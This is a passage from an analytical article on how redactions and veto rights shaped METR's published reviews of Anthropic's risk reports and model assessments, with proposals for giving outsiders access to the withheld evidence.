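Outside evaluators could settle some of these questions if they could publish what they see, but Anthropic's arrangements with METR show how difficult that is. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report. METR had far better access for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version.

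METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals would be a reason to redact even if it had no wish to mislead anyone. But redaction also lets a company benefit from a dramatic finding while outsiders can't test the evidence behind it. METR was free to state its main conclusions, so Anthropic could not turn a finding of no acceleration into a doubling. Anthropic still decided which supporting evidence the public would see, so the published case could look too weak or too strong, depending on whether the company removed the most convincing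 figures or the most doubtful ones. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the hidden evidence is stronger.

The problem will grow if companies keep their best systems to themselves, because outsiders would be unable to test the models that matter most to the feedback loop. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the interview study expected AI with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments.

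Anthropic could publish the missing evidence after a delay, when it would be less useful to competitors. Mowshowitz prefers the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the full assessment in confidence and question the people who wrote it, without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.
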